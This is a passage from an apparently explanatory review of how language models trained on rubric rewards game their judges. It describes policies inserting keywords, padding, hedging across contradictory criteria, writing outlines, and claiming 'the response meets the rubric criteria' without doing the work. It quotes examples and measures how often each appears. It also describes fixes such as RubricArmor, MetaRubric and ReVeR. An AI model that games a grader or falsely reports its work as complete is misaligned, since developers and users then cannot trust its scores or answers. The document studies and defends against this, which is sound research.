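| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

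A paraphrase shouldn't change the score, so the last row roughly shows the noise. Under additive scoring, naming an item raises the score by far more than that, with an interval of 5.9 to 8.7 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowers the score by no more than the noise.

Both results are large compared with the value of a single criterion. With about 30 criteria per question, an average criterion is worth roughly 3 points, so naming an item earned about as much as meeting two criteria. Some of this may come from overlap, since the team classed 11.3% of the medical criteria as duplicates, and one term could earn points from several duplicates.

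Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by less than the value of an average criterion. The answer may have repeated the advice elsewhere, or may not have met the relevant criterion even before the deletion. If the two effects simply add up, deleting the most important advice and adding a medical term would raise an answer's score by about 6 points.

Responses earned points for specific items of the kind that medical rubrics list, such as a particular condition or test, and nothing for only naming the topic. A sentence like "This has to do with the thermodynamics of auto-ionization" would probably not have helped here, though a careless judge might credit it.

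### Why the test works without training

Let $e(y)$ be the edited version of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The test estimates the average effect of the edit on the reward:

$$\Delta_e = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, e(y)) - R(x, y)\right]$$

If two answers in a GRPO group differ only by the edit, their advantages differ by the change in reward divided by the group's standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, an answer that named an extra item would have an advantage 0.73 higher than an otherwise identical answer. Training would favour the answer with the extra item, even though readers would learn nothing more from it.

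The researchers can therefore measure what the reward encourages by rewriting and rescoring a few hundred answers, without updating the policy. A developer could use the same test to find a weak rubric before paying for a training run.

The test can't predict everything training will do. GRPO can reinforce a behaviour only if the policy sometimes produces it, and the test covers only the edits someone thought to try. The gain in reward may also shrink during training, because a policy that already names an item gains nothing by naming it again.

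### Where keywords still pay

The team repeated the naming edit on 300 training prompts in each of three other domains. For comparison, they tried an edit closer to padding, which added relevant material that no criterion asked for.

| Domain | Name an item | Add unrequested substance | Naming edits that left the reward unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | 37 of 300 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | 66 of 300 |
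| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | 71 of 300 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | 195 of 300 |

Keyword insertion still works against a language-model judge, at least on medical rubrics. It helped slightly in dialogue and had no detectable benefit in writing or science. Science criteria often require derivations, such as finding a threshold energy from a conserved quantity in relativity. All the training rewards in this study came from one judge, Doubao-mini, so the differences between domains must come from the questions, answers and rubrics. A stricter or more lenient judge might give different results.

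In every domain, adding substance raised the reward much more than naming an item did. A rubric that resists word matching can therefore still reward padding, which helps explain why appropriateness fell in science too. But naming an item is easier, since a model can recall the name of a disease without knowing how to tell whether the patient has it.

The criterion about addressing the question and staying in scope, which reduced the harm from padding, also reduces the gain from naming. Adding it to every rubric cut that gain from 7.3 points to 3.0 under additive scoring. The training judge failed 54.0% of the unedited answers on this criterion, and 81.7% after the team inserted rubric terms.

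However, when DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample, it judged that 52.0% of the failures among unedited answers were unwarranted, as were 67.3% of those among answers edited only to add detail. The criterion seems to discourage word matching partly by penalizing answers that should have passed.

### How wording invites the exploit

Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI warn that "surface-anchored criteria" can reward responses to the wording of a request over responses to the user's intent. In their example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish and fluently summarizes an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric writer who takes "improve my Spanish" at face value might reward a list of beginner vocabulary. The user plainly needs something more advanced, and a policy trained on that rubric would learn to respond to the phrase instead of the context.

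To avoid this, the company's rubric writers first read several model answers. They then restate in their own words what the user wants and why, and write the criteria from that restatement.

The verb in a criterion also affects how much an answer must do to satisfy it. Gunjal and colleagues print a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. Under an optional criterion, the answer may "mention" that a blood measurement indicates severe acidosis, which takes only a phrase. Under a more heavily weighted one, it should "explain" why doctors give only part of the calculated dose at first. A third requires the calculation itself, 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780, so naming the formula isn't enough.

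A criterion that asks for an explanation should also say what the explanation must contain. Another of their rubrics, about why boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, requires an explanation of the principle "like dissolves like". An answer could name the principle without explaining it by saying, "Boric acid dissolves better in ethanol because like dissolves like." The criterion also specifies that the explanation should contrast polar ethanol with non-polar benzene, so a careful judge can see that this answer lacks the contrast. If the criterion just said "explains the polarity principle", the judge would have to decide what counts as an explanation.

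Exam rubrics can draw the same distinction by awarding separate points for naming a factor and for explaining its effect. Rao and Callison-Burch report on 327 students who had to explain why removing each successive electron from silicon takes more energy. While 83.8% correctly cited the decrease in repulsion between electrons, only 63.3% related it to a decrease in potential energy. At least a fifth of the students therefore named the factor without making the connection. The two criteria had almost equal weights, so those students earned about half the points for the pair. There is no reason to think they were gaming the exam, since naming a factor is easier than explaining its effect.

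Rubrics can lose the connection between facts and what they explain when writers follow the common advice to make criteria atomic, so that each tests one thing. If they split the explanation of water's pH into "mentions auto-ionization" and "mentions that heat is absorbed", an answer can meet both without connecting either to the pH. Mehta and colleagues argue that applying this advice too literally weakens the reward, and recommend the smallest unit that is still meaningful. ProRubric similarly instructs the model that rewrites the criteria to exclude any that a judge could settle by scanning for a keyword. Under the resulting rubrics, naming an item still raised scores by 2.2 points on average, but the interval ran from −0.1 to 4.5, so the true effect could be zero.

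### Checking that the verdict changes

Mehta and colleagues also describe a way to test each criterion before training. The writer drafts the criterion, grades a reference answer by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict. If it doesn't, the writer looks for ambiguity in the criterion's wording. The writer then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too.

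For the pH criterion, a writer could take an answer that explains how absorbed heat lowers the pH and delete the explanation, leaving only "endothermic auto-ionization". If the judge still awards the 9 points, the criterion needs rewording.

The check can also reveal criteria that are too strict. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge objected to the words "his heart". The writers fixed this by defining alliteration as repeating the initial consonant sounds of stressed syllables.

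The company trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts with expert-written rubrics that had gone through this process. On prompts kept out of training, the model met an average of 73.4% of the criteria, up from 57.9% before training. The team compared answers from before and after training, looking for ones that matched the wording of criteria without the substance, and found no systematic decline in quality. This is encouraging, but the team gives no counts from the inspection and trained the model only once. They also didn't train a comparison model on rubrics that had skipped the checks, so it is unclear how much the checks helped.

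### Repairing a rubric by attacking it

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate the search for weak criteria. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model has written from the question alone. It then alternates between two steps:

- **Attack.** A model writes a complete answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task in some important way, and describes the failure. The attack succeeds if the rubric's judge gives the answer full marks and a separate quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the failure is real and serious.
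- **Repair.** Another model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the failure. The judge grades the same answer again, and it must now fail at least one criterion. A reviewer then checks that the change is justified and doesn't rule out other valid answers.

The process runs for up to seven rounds but stops early if three in a row produce no accepted change. In one of the team's examples, a rubric required a definition of convergence without specifying its content. An answer with a wrong definition received full marks until the repaired rubric stated the correct one. An attack on the pH rubric might produce the answer at the start of this section, and a repair might require answers to state that warming water produces more hydrogen ions and so lowers the pH.

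Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, where one answer in each pair was known to be better. The unrepaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, counting ties as half. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. The average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 on one group of tests, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria rather than longer lists.

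Writing out a deliberately flawed answer was important. When the attacker only described possible failures, accuracy was 71.7%, little better than with no repair. Accuracy was 72.8% when the attacker wrote answers without deliberate flaws.

The repaired rubrics also worked better in training. The team trained three small models with GRPO on 2,000 real user questions, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. On HealthBench Hard, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 28.9 before training, 29.6 after training on the unrepaired rubrics and 32.2 after training on the repaired ones.

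These tests measure overall quality, so they provide only indirect evidence that the trained models do less word matching. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the repaired rubric. The same underlying model also serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If it gets a concept wrong, it may never flag a wrong explanation as a flaw, and that explanation will continue to satisfy the criterion.

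## Hedging to satisfy contradictory criteria

A policy can also collect points by taking both sides of a question. If one criterion rewards a claim and another rewards its opposite, an answer that makes both claims can earn points for both, even though the reader can't tell which to believe. Hedging here means qualifying an answer until it commits to nothing. The word ordinarily includes admitting doubt and giving advice that depends on the circumstances, and good answers often do both.

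### Why separate marks reward both sides

Gunjal and colleagues recommend criteria that a judge can assess "in isolation", and many judges do assess each criterion separately. The judge that Yazdani and colleagues use receives one criterion at a time and replies only that it is present or not present. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) leaves out even the user's question, so its judge sees only the answer and one criterion. When a passage meets the criterion, this kind of setup does little to make the judge check whether another passage retracts it. Mahmoud and colleagues give their judge all the criteria at once, so it could detect a conflict, but it still marks each criterion separately.

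Suppose the pH rubric had a fourth criterion, worth 7 points, for stating that pure water always has a pH of 7. That statement is false and contradicts the 10-point criterion about pH varying with temperature. The rubric would then total 30 points.

| Answer | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Committed: "Pure water has a pH of 7 only at about 25 °C. The pH falls as the water warms, so always report the temperature along with the pH." | 10 + 4 | 0.47 |
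| Hedged: "Pure water's pH varies with temperature, although pure water always has a pH of 7. Always report the temperature along with the pH." | 10 + 4 + 7 | 0.70 |

Even a committed answer that met all three original criteria would earn only 23/30, or 0.77. A hedged answer that also mentioned the absorbed heat would earn 1.00. In general, if two contradictory criteria have positive weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ in a rubric worth $W$ points, a consistent answer can score at most

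$$1 - \frac{\min(w_a, w_b)}{W}$$

and only an answer that contradicts itself can score higher.

Hedging can also raise the reward when every rubric is consistent, because the policy doesn't see the rubric. Suppose that, given the policy's information, there is a 60% chance that the rubric gives $w$ points for one claim and a 40% chance that it gives them for the opposite claim. Stating only the more likely claim earns $0.6w$ on average, while stating both earns $w$ every time. If the rubric also deducted $w$ points for the wrong claim, stating both would earn nothing and stating only the more likely one would earn $0.2w$ on average. But most rubrics put little weight on penalties.

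### Telling hedging from honest caution

The parent of the six-week-old with a fever might receive any of these qualified answers:

| Kind of answer | Example | What the parent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated uncertainty | "This is probably a virus, but only tests can rule out a serious infection, so go to hospital now." | Go to hospital |
| Conditional advice | "If the baby is limp or struggling to breathe, call an ambulance. Otherwise, go to hospital now." | Check the baby, then choose |
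| Empty hedging | "The baby may need to see a doctor urgently, although many fevers can be safely watched at home." | Nothing in particular |

A useful test for empty hedging is to ask what the reader would do after reading the answer. Calibrated uncertainty helps the reader decide despite the doubt that remains. Conditional advice gives the reader a fact to check and a different action for each result. Empty hedging lists the options without giving the reader a way to choose between them.

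Readers need to be able to act on an answer, but the evidence in it also has to support that action. *MARO* (2026) tests systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, and it describes one that usually responded to unanswerable questions by noting the missing evidence and then giving a nearby figure. A reader who acted on a figure from another year could be misled as badly as by a confident error.

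*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) draws similar distinctions for legal answers. It gives a model credit for asking a question only if the missing fact would change the legal answer or the authority that controls it. It gives credit for abstaining when the available material supports no useful conclusion, but even then the model should normally decline only the unsupported conclusion and help with the rest.

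Automatic measures of hedging tend to blur these differences. The yes-or-no detector in *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats as hedging, so it could flag all three answers to the parent. The middle level of the five-point scale in *Clash of Languages* (2026) describes an answer with several caveats but a clear core position. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) doesn't count an answer as hedging if it raises an opposing view only to refute it strongly. None of these measures tests whether the reader could act on the answer, so a higher score wouldn't by itself show rubric gaming.

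### How contradictions get into rubrics

One route is merging criteria from several authors. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan and found contradictions that they attribute to combining different physicians' rubrics. In one conversation, a breastfeeding mother with postpartum depression asks when to take her antidepressant so that she feels less groggy. Her rubric includes these criteria:

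- 7 points for suggesting that she could split or skip a dose if fatigue builds up.
- A 10-point deduction for recommending such changes without advising her to consult her psychiatrist first.
- An 8-point deduction for suggesting that schedule changes always require seeing a healthcare provider first.

An answer that only suggests splitting the dose scores -3. Also suggesting that the patient ask her psychiatrist first avoids a 10-point deduction and raises the score to 7, but stating firmly that she must ask first lowers it to -1. The best-scoring answer on these three criteria therefore mentions splitting the dose and consulting the psychiatrist, but is vague about whether the consultation is necessary. During review, one physician warned that stopping an antidepressant without supervision risks withdrawal and relapse, and the team changed the 7-point reward for suggesting a split dose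 into a 10-point deduction.

Another HealthBench user asks for a plain yes or no on whether an unknown herbal mix definitely cures migraines. The rubric gives 10 points for saying that it can't definitely cure them, and 2 points for saying concisely that it can. The answer "It can cure migraines, but not definitely" could earn all 12 points, while a plain "no" would earn 10 at most.

Merging machine-written criteria carries the same risk. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) combines criteria that a model writes from the viewpoints of several roles. It removes only exact duplicates and keeps criteria that are "potentially in tension", because a model asked to resolve conflicts could introduce its own bias. The final review in *RubricArmor* requires each criterion to be atomic, self-contained and distinct from the others, but two contradictory criteria can meet all three requirements.

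General-purpose criteria can also conflict with the needs of a particular prompt. *PReMISE* (2026) lists 20 criteria for everyday assistant conversations. One requires the answer to state its position in the first sentence "without deferral, preamble, or ambiguity", while another requires it to ask for clarification when the user's intent is ambiguous. Both apply to a message like "My baby has a fever". A good answer can satisfy them honestly by opening with "Go to hospital now if your baby is under three months old" and then asking the baby's age. Criteria that reward decisiveness are therefore often compatible with criteria that reward caution, but writing one confident sentence and another that withdraws it may be easier for a policy.

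Developers can catch some contradictions before training. *CriterAlign* (2026), a paper on judging code, has a model compare each new criterion with those already accepted and flag direct contradictions, such as one requiring what another forbids. This check should catch the invented pH item. It would probably miss a tension between decisiveness and caution, because the model is instructed not to flag differences in emphasis.

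*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* generates several checklists independently and keeps only the items that appear in most of them. Any two items that survive must appear together in at least one checklist, so they can't contradict each other if every checklist is consistent. The method also requires the reference answer to pass every essential item, which a consistent answer couldn't do if two of those items were contradictory.

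*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) says more broadly that rubric writers should ensure that any answer that meets every positive criterion and triggers no negative one is actually good. The pH rubric with the invented item breaks this rule because only a self-contradictory answer can get full marks.

### How common are contradictory criteria?

No one seems to have published a rate for contradictions between criteria, but Hisada and colleagues come closest. Reviewers flagged 67 items in the group's adapted rubrics, which contain 1,022 criteria, and about a third of these problems came from the original HealthBench. Those roughly 22 items also include duplicates, unfinished sentences and questionable medical claims, so only some are contradictions. The reviewers didn't systematically compare every pair of criteria and could have missed some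 contradictions.

*Position* (2026) found that 28 of the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a benchmark based on clinicians' chats, contradicted the medical guideline they referred to, though not necessarily one another. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) studied 1,345 comparisons in which criteria favoured different answers and the rubric didn't determine which was better. Without extended reasoning, six open-weight judges still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of cases. This shows that judges often hide a conflict by choosing a side, but such trade-offs between criteria are much more common than outright contradictions.

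Hedging to satisfy contradictory criteria may have received little attention because researchers don't usually treat contradiction as a separate rubric defect. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways a rubric can fail, including redundancy and badly chosen weights, but contradiction is not one of them.

### Does training increase hedging?

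Support for this exploit comes more from argument than from measurement. The main experiments on rubric gaming don't report how often answers hedge before and after training. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the judge made, and no category covers hedging. Their method could easily miss it, because if an answer contains two contradictory claims, strict judges may credit both and leave no disagreement to classify. The edit test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't include a hedging edit either. Researchers could add one by inserting the opposite of an answer's main claim and scoring the answer again.

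The indirect evidence is mixed. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) found that training with GRPO on rubric rewards led to significantly more false claims, which suggests that models learned to assert more rather than hedge more. In the environments used in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), many of the low-reward answers were cautiously hedged. Those rewards didn't come from rubrics, but training discourages hedging when hedged answers score low.

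*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) gives a closer example of the exploit. To study misalignment, the team deliberately rewarded models for giving dangerous advice, as judged by a language model. Some models often earned the reward while in effect disowning the advice by attributing it to a special "mode". The team added a "hedged" verdict with a reward of zero. However, the judge had no rubric, and earlier training had prepared the models to use such modes.

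There is better evidence that rubric judges reward non-committal text. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the policy model to ask where the patient lives. The model only notes that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule, yet the judge awards the points.

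One test of how often this happens used 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion. GPT-5.5 deleted the content the criterion required and left the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still awarded the points in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. These rates could be too high if some deletions were incomplete. They also cover all kinds of generic text, including safety advice and empty assurances, so they don't show how much of the credit went to hedging.

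### Paired prompts and support checks

Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric (October 2026), reduces the reward for non-committal answers. It pairs each training prompt with a copy that has one relevant fact changed, and gives each version its own rubric. For example, one prompt might ask whether water with a pH of 6.5 is acidic at 25 °C, and the other might ask about 60 °C. The water is slightly acidic at 25 °C but not at 60 °C, where neutral water has a pH of about 6.5. "It may be acidic or neutral, depending on conditions" fits both prompts but should fail both rubrics. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO compares all 16 in one group.

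Pairing wouldn't necessarily stop an answer that asserts both conclusions, since it would contain the required claim whichever rubric applied. MetaRubric therefore has the judge give each criterion three scores from 0 to 1, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score, $\rho_k$. For a rubric with no penalties, the rubric reward is

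$$R = \min\left(\frac{\sum_k w_k \rho_k}{\sum_k w_k},\; U\right) \cdot \frac{1+Q}{2}$$

where $U$ rates how well the evidence supports the answer's claims as a whole, and $Q$ is the lowest of its ratings for relevance, coherence and concision.

The hedged pH answer scored 0.70, but its claim that pure water always has a pH of 7 is false. The support score for that claim should be 0, which removes the 7 points and leaves 14/30, or 0.47. If the judge sets $U$ at 0.5 and $Q$ at 0.2 because the answer contradicts itself, the reward falls to 0.47 × 0.6, or 0.28. The committed answer still scores 0.47 if it gets full marks for support and quality.

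Support checks can instead encourage a model to write too little. In early runs of *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) that rewarded only factual support, answers shrank sharply within a few training steps because writing less was the safest way to avoid unsupported sentences. MetaRubric counters this by scoring whether the answer contains the required content. It also adds a smaller reward when a separate model can answer multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's answer, which should be difficult if that answer takes both sides.

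Between stages of training, MetaRubric can clarify an ambiguous criterion, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It also shifts weight toward the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often. But a revision must preserve the original requirement, so if a rubric starts with two contradictory criteria, both remain.

The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter models on HealthBench Hard's accuracy criteria and on MMOral-OPG, a set of questions about dental X-rays.

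| Training | HealthBench Hard | MMOral-OPG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Ordinary GRPO, fixed rubric | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| MetaRubric | 13.02 | 26.35 |
| MetaRubric without support and content checks | 11.80 | 23.76 |
| MetaRubric with wording and weights frozen | 9.85 | 21.95 |
| Retraining on MetaRubric's final rubric | 9.04 | 21.78 |

Removing the checks lowered the score by 1.22 points on the first benchmark and 2.59 on the second. Freezing the rubric lowered it more, leaving the policy slightly below ordinary GRPO even though training still used the paired prompts and the checks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to depend on changing the rubric during training. Using the final rubric from the start recovered little of the gain, perhaps because its wording and weights suited errors that the policy makes only late in training.

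Fan and Yoon trained each configuration once, so small differences could be due to chance. Dr. GRPO, a different version of the GRPO algorithm, reached 13.28 on HealthBench Hard without any of MetaRubric's additions. Every variant in the ablations kept the paired prompts, so the experiments can't show how much pairing helps. None of the benchmark scores measures how often answers hedge.

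## Claiming that a criterion is met instead of meeting it

A policy can also write a compliance claim, which is a sentence stating that the answer meets a requirement when the content that would meet it is missing. The claim describes the answer and adds nothing about the subject, whereas word matching at least gives the reader a relevant term.

Suppose the policy adds the sentence "This response fully explains why the pH changes" to the 14-point pH answer without adding an explanation. If the judge credits the 9-point criterion on auto-ionization because of that sentence, this judge error raises the score from 0.61 to 1.00.

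The table shows compliance claims and three related behaviours, each next to the legitimate writing it resembles.

| Behaviour | Example | Legitimate counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance claim | "The derivation is complete," with no derivation | "The derivation has three steps," followed by the steps |
| Self-praise | "This is a comprehensive, well-organized answer" | "This advice applies only to adults" |
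| Closing self-assessment | "All your instructions have been followed" | Putting a solution back into the equation to check it |
| Answer outline | "Discuss how heat affects auto-ionization" | The same line, for a user who asked how to plan an essay |

A good test for the first three is to delete the sentence. Without the note about adults, a parent might give a child the wrong dose. The reader loses nothing if "this is a comprehensive answer" is deleted, so deleting it should not change a correct verdict. An outline needs a different test. It is only a plan if the answer goes on to do what it says, for example by giving the explanation further down.

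### Why a judge accepts the claim

If the criterion is "derives the distribution", the compliance claim "the distribution is derived" looks like a direct yes to the judge's question. The judge can accept the claim from that sentence alone, but has to search the whole answer and conclude that it contains no derivation in order to reject it.

The format of the judge's reply can make this worse. In the training runs of Wang and colleagues, the judge returned "true" or "false" for every criterion at once, with no explanations, so it never had to point to the passage that earned the points. A single sentence about meeting the rubric could also influence the verdict on every criterion. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them separately. (Researchers can also plant a weakness in a judge deliberately, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes of a project called CHERRL,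 but nobody planted one here.)

A simple model shows why training would favour the habit. Let $q$ be the score that a careful judge would give an answer, and let $c$ be the share of the missing points that the claim wins from the actual judge. If all the weights are positive, the reward is

$$R = q + c\,(1 - q)$$

With $c$ at 0.5, an answer that deserves 0.2 scores 0.6, while one that deserves 0.8 scores 0.9, so the worst answers gain the most. A policy that already makes the claim also gains less from adding real content. Raising $q$ by 0.1 raises its reward by only 0.05, because it already gets half of those points from the claim.

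A policy trained with GRPO would quickly learn to make such claims. If eight answers to a prompt are equally good and only one claims to meet the criterion, that answer's advantage is about +2.6, however small the extra reward. Once all eight make the claim, it no longer affects the advantages, but training also does little to remove it.

### Full marks for a missing derivation

Wang and colleagues found a policy that relied heavily on claiming to meet criteria instead of meeting them. A 32-billion-parameter teacher model, which could see the rubrics, wrote answers to RubricHub's science questions. The policy, a small Qwen2.5 model, learned to imitate those answers and then trained on rubric scores from Qwen3-32B.

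One task is to derive a Boltzmann distribution (the probability of each state of a physical system at a given temperature) under a minimum-separation constraint. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy's answer describes a derivation without carrying it out. It states that a count "is first presented", that the partition function follows, and that "the final Boltzmann distribution is derived". It also states that every section is clearly labelled and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave it 1.000. An answer with the actual formulas, from a comparison run, scored 0.648.

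The first answer also states that it is at least 7,000 words long. This can't be true, because the judge could read at most 8,192 tokens, including the question and the rubric, and 7,000 English words usually take about 9,000 tokens.

To see how common such answers were, the team searched for references to the rubric and for phrases describing an answer's own correctness, structure or length. At step 600 the search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers, or 75.2%. Qwen3-32B then graded the flagged answers again, with instructions to give no credit for bare claims and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. Finally, the team removed credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

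| Scoring of the same 4,096 answers | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 |
| Same judge, new instructions | 0.422 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

The unflagged answers kept their original scores, so the whole drop came from the flagged ones, which lost an average of 0.57. If the second grading is right, more than half of the original score on those answers was unearned.

If the correct score for the answers was 0.404, $c$ is about 0.71 in the simple model. Adding real content would then have brought this policy only 29% of the normal reward. For 41.2% of prompts, all eight answers received full marks, so the rubric scores no longer separated good answers from bad ones and the policy could learn nothing from them. A length penalty could still give those answers different rewards.

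The corrected score of 0.404 is an estimate. It is too high if the phrase search missed claims in unusual wording, because those claims kept their points. It is too low if the new instructions made the judge stricter about everything. The comparison run's mean barely moved, from 0.894 to 0.889, but that doesn't rule out a stricter judge. The search flagged only 1.7% of the run's answers, so the judge regraded very few honest ones.

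Even so, the size of the drop is informative because the judge didn't change. Qwen3-32B could reject these claims but hadn't done so under its original instructions, so a developer who sees this kind of inflation may not need a stronger judge.

### Outlines in place of answers

In another run, Wang and colleagues asked the teacher for a complete answer without telling it to maximize the rubric score. The policy that imitated these answers developed a different habit during reinforcement learning, which was to write instructions for an answer.

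One user asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, which rearranges the scattered pieces of files on a disk. The user also asked how these drives differ technically from hard disks and about the role of wear leveling, which spreads writes across a drive's memory cells. The judge gave 30 out of 30 to the policy's reply, which contained lines such as "Discuss the performance implications of defragmentation on SSDs" and told the reader to provide a quantitative example of how 100,000 writes shorten a drive's life.

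One line of the outline is an instruction to state clearly that defragmentation is unnecessary for modern drives, so the reader still learns the conclusion. An outline, like word matching, can therefore meet a criterion that requires only a mention.

A rule flagged any answer in which at least five bullet points began with an instruction such as "Discuss" or "Provide". After 896 steps, it flagged 42.6% of answers. When Qwen3-32B regraded the answers and required evidence that the content was present, the mean score fell from 0.677 to 0.362.

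The rule can flag valid answers, so the 42.6% is not the rate of gaming. For example, someone who asks how to prepare a lab report should get a list of instructions, and five bullets beginning with "Provide" may be exactly right. The fall in the score is better evidence of gaming because it depends on whether the judge could find the content, but it comes from one run and one judge.

Anyone who wanted the explanation would see at once that an outline hadn't given it. A narrated derivation is harder to spot, especially for a reader who skims or doesn't know what the formulas should look like.

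### When the claim breaks the rule

Claiming to meet a criterion can even cause an answer to fail it. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on rewards from four rubric-based systems. Two of them, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, compare two answers and choose the one that better fits a rubric. The other two are versions of Liu and Wang's own system, ReVeR, which scores each answer separately and can run a short program to check things like word counts.

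The team then counted certain habits in each policy's answers to two instruction-following benchmarks, IFEval and MulDimIF.

| Reward used in training | IFEval: ends with a summary or self-assessment (of 541) | IFEval: of those, explicitly claims compliance | MulDimIF: claims compliance (of 1,200) | MulDimIF: capitalization constraints failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 14 | 4% |
| Rubric-RM | 17 | 1 | 47 | 34% |
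| Rubric-ARM | 133 | 56 | 228 | 63% |
| ReVeR | 15 | 2 | 20 | 7% |
| ReVeR, rubric writer trained further | 23 | 2 | 25 | 4% |

The policy trained on Rubric-ARM claimed compliance in 228 of 1,200 MulDimIF answers (19%) and failed 63% of the capitalization constraints. The claims probably caused some of these failures. If a user asks for everything in lowercase, a closing note that begins with a capital letter breaks the constraint, even if the rest of the answer follows it.

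The IFEval results support this explanation. Under strict scoring, which checks the whole answer, the policy fully satisfied 63.4% of prompts, down from 72.1% before training. Loose scoring also retests the answer with its first line, last line or markdown emphasis removed, and there the policy reached 75.4%, slightly above the untrained model's 74.5%. The main text of its answers still followed the instructions about as well as before, and the drop in the strict score came from what the policy had added around that text.

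However, claims of compliance can't explain all the capitalization failures. The Rubric-RM policy failed 34% of the capitalization constraints but claimed compliance in only 47 answers. The Rubric-ARM policy also opened 117 IFEval answers with a heading or a bold line after training, up from 17 before, and a heading can break a capitalization rule too.

Ordinary quality comparisons didn't expose the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to difficult user requests, the Rubric-ARM policy scored 62.0, up from 52.9 for the untrained model. Adjusting for style reduced the gain from 9.1 points to 2.5, so the same presentation can evidently also raise scores from a judge without a rubric.

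Training on rubrics doesn't inevitably produce this habit, since the other three rewards led to few explicit claims. What prevented it is less clear. ReVeR differs from Rubric-ARM in how it writes rubrics, how it scores answers and whether it can run programs, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of any one difference. Rubric-RM also reads answers in pairs without running programs, and its policy rarely made explicit claims. The team trained each policy only once.

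How a developer uses the reward may also matter. In a separate run, Rubric-ARM only picked the best and worst of eight answers to each prompt, and the policy trained on those fixed pairs. Its strict IFEval score rose to 73.9%. The team doesn't report how often this policy claimed compliance, but its score didn't collapse like that of the policy repeatedly optimized against the same reward model.

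One clear advantage of programs is that a claim can't change what they count. A judge that can't count has no way to check an answer's claim that it contains enough of something. For example, one user asked for a college recommendation in which the letter "p" appeared at least 15 times. One candidate answer contained 16 and the other 13. ReVeR's judge ran a count and chose the right answer in all six trials. Rubric-ARM's judge read both answers and chose the wrong one every time, once explaining that only the answer with 13 met the requirement.

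ReVeR also guards against the judge claiming without evidence that a criterion is met. If a program fails and no attempts remain, the judge must name the missing result and must not say that it verified anything. A required property counts as unmet if there isn't enough evidence for it. But programs can only check properties that software can compute, such as length, format and forbidden words, so ReVeR's judge still relies on reading to assess relevance or the quality of an explanation.

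### Criteria that penalize self-praise

This behavior appeared soon after researchers began training models on rubrics for open-ended tasks. In August 2025, Huang and colleagues reported that their policy quickly learned to exploit specific criteria, especially in early training stages that targeted only a few abilities. They examined answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks into types, and wrote a separate rubric to catch them in all later stages.

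The rubric they print has a language model look for two things:

- **Opening praise.** The first sentence compliments the user's question, as in "This is a great question."
- **Self-evaluation.** The answer praises itself, as in "The following content is a well-structured and comprehensive response." The instructions also cover notes and bold labels that vouch for the answer's structure, tone or sources.

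An answer with either feature scores zero, however good the rest of it is. This is severe, because a harmless "great question" can cancel the reward for excellent advice. But a policy can avoid the penalty without leaving out anything the reader needs, so the rule shouldn't do much harm once the policy has learned it.

A bigger weakness is that it is narrow. The self-evaluation patterns match praise, so they might miss a neutral claim such as "The final Boltzmann distribution is derived" or an outline, which doesn't evaluate itself.

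Huang and colleagues say the new rubric prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer, more productive training. They don't report how often self-praise occurred before and after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown.

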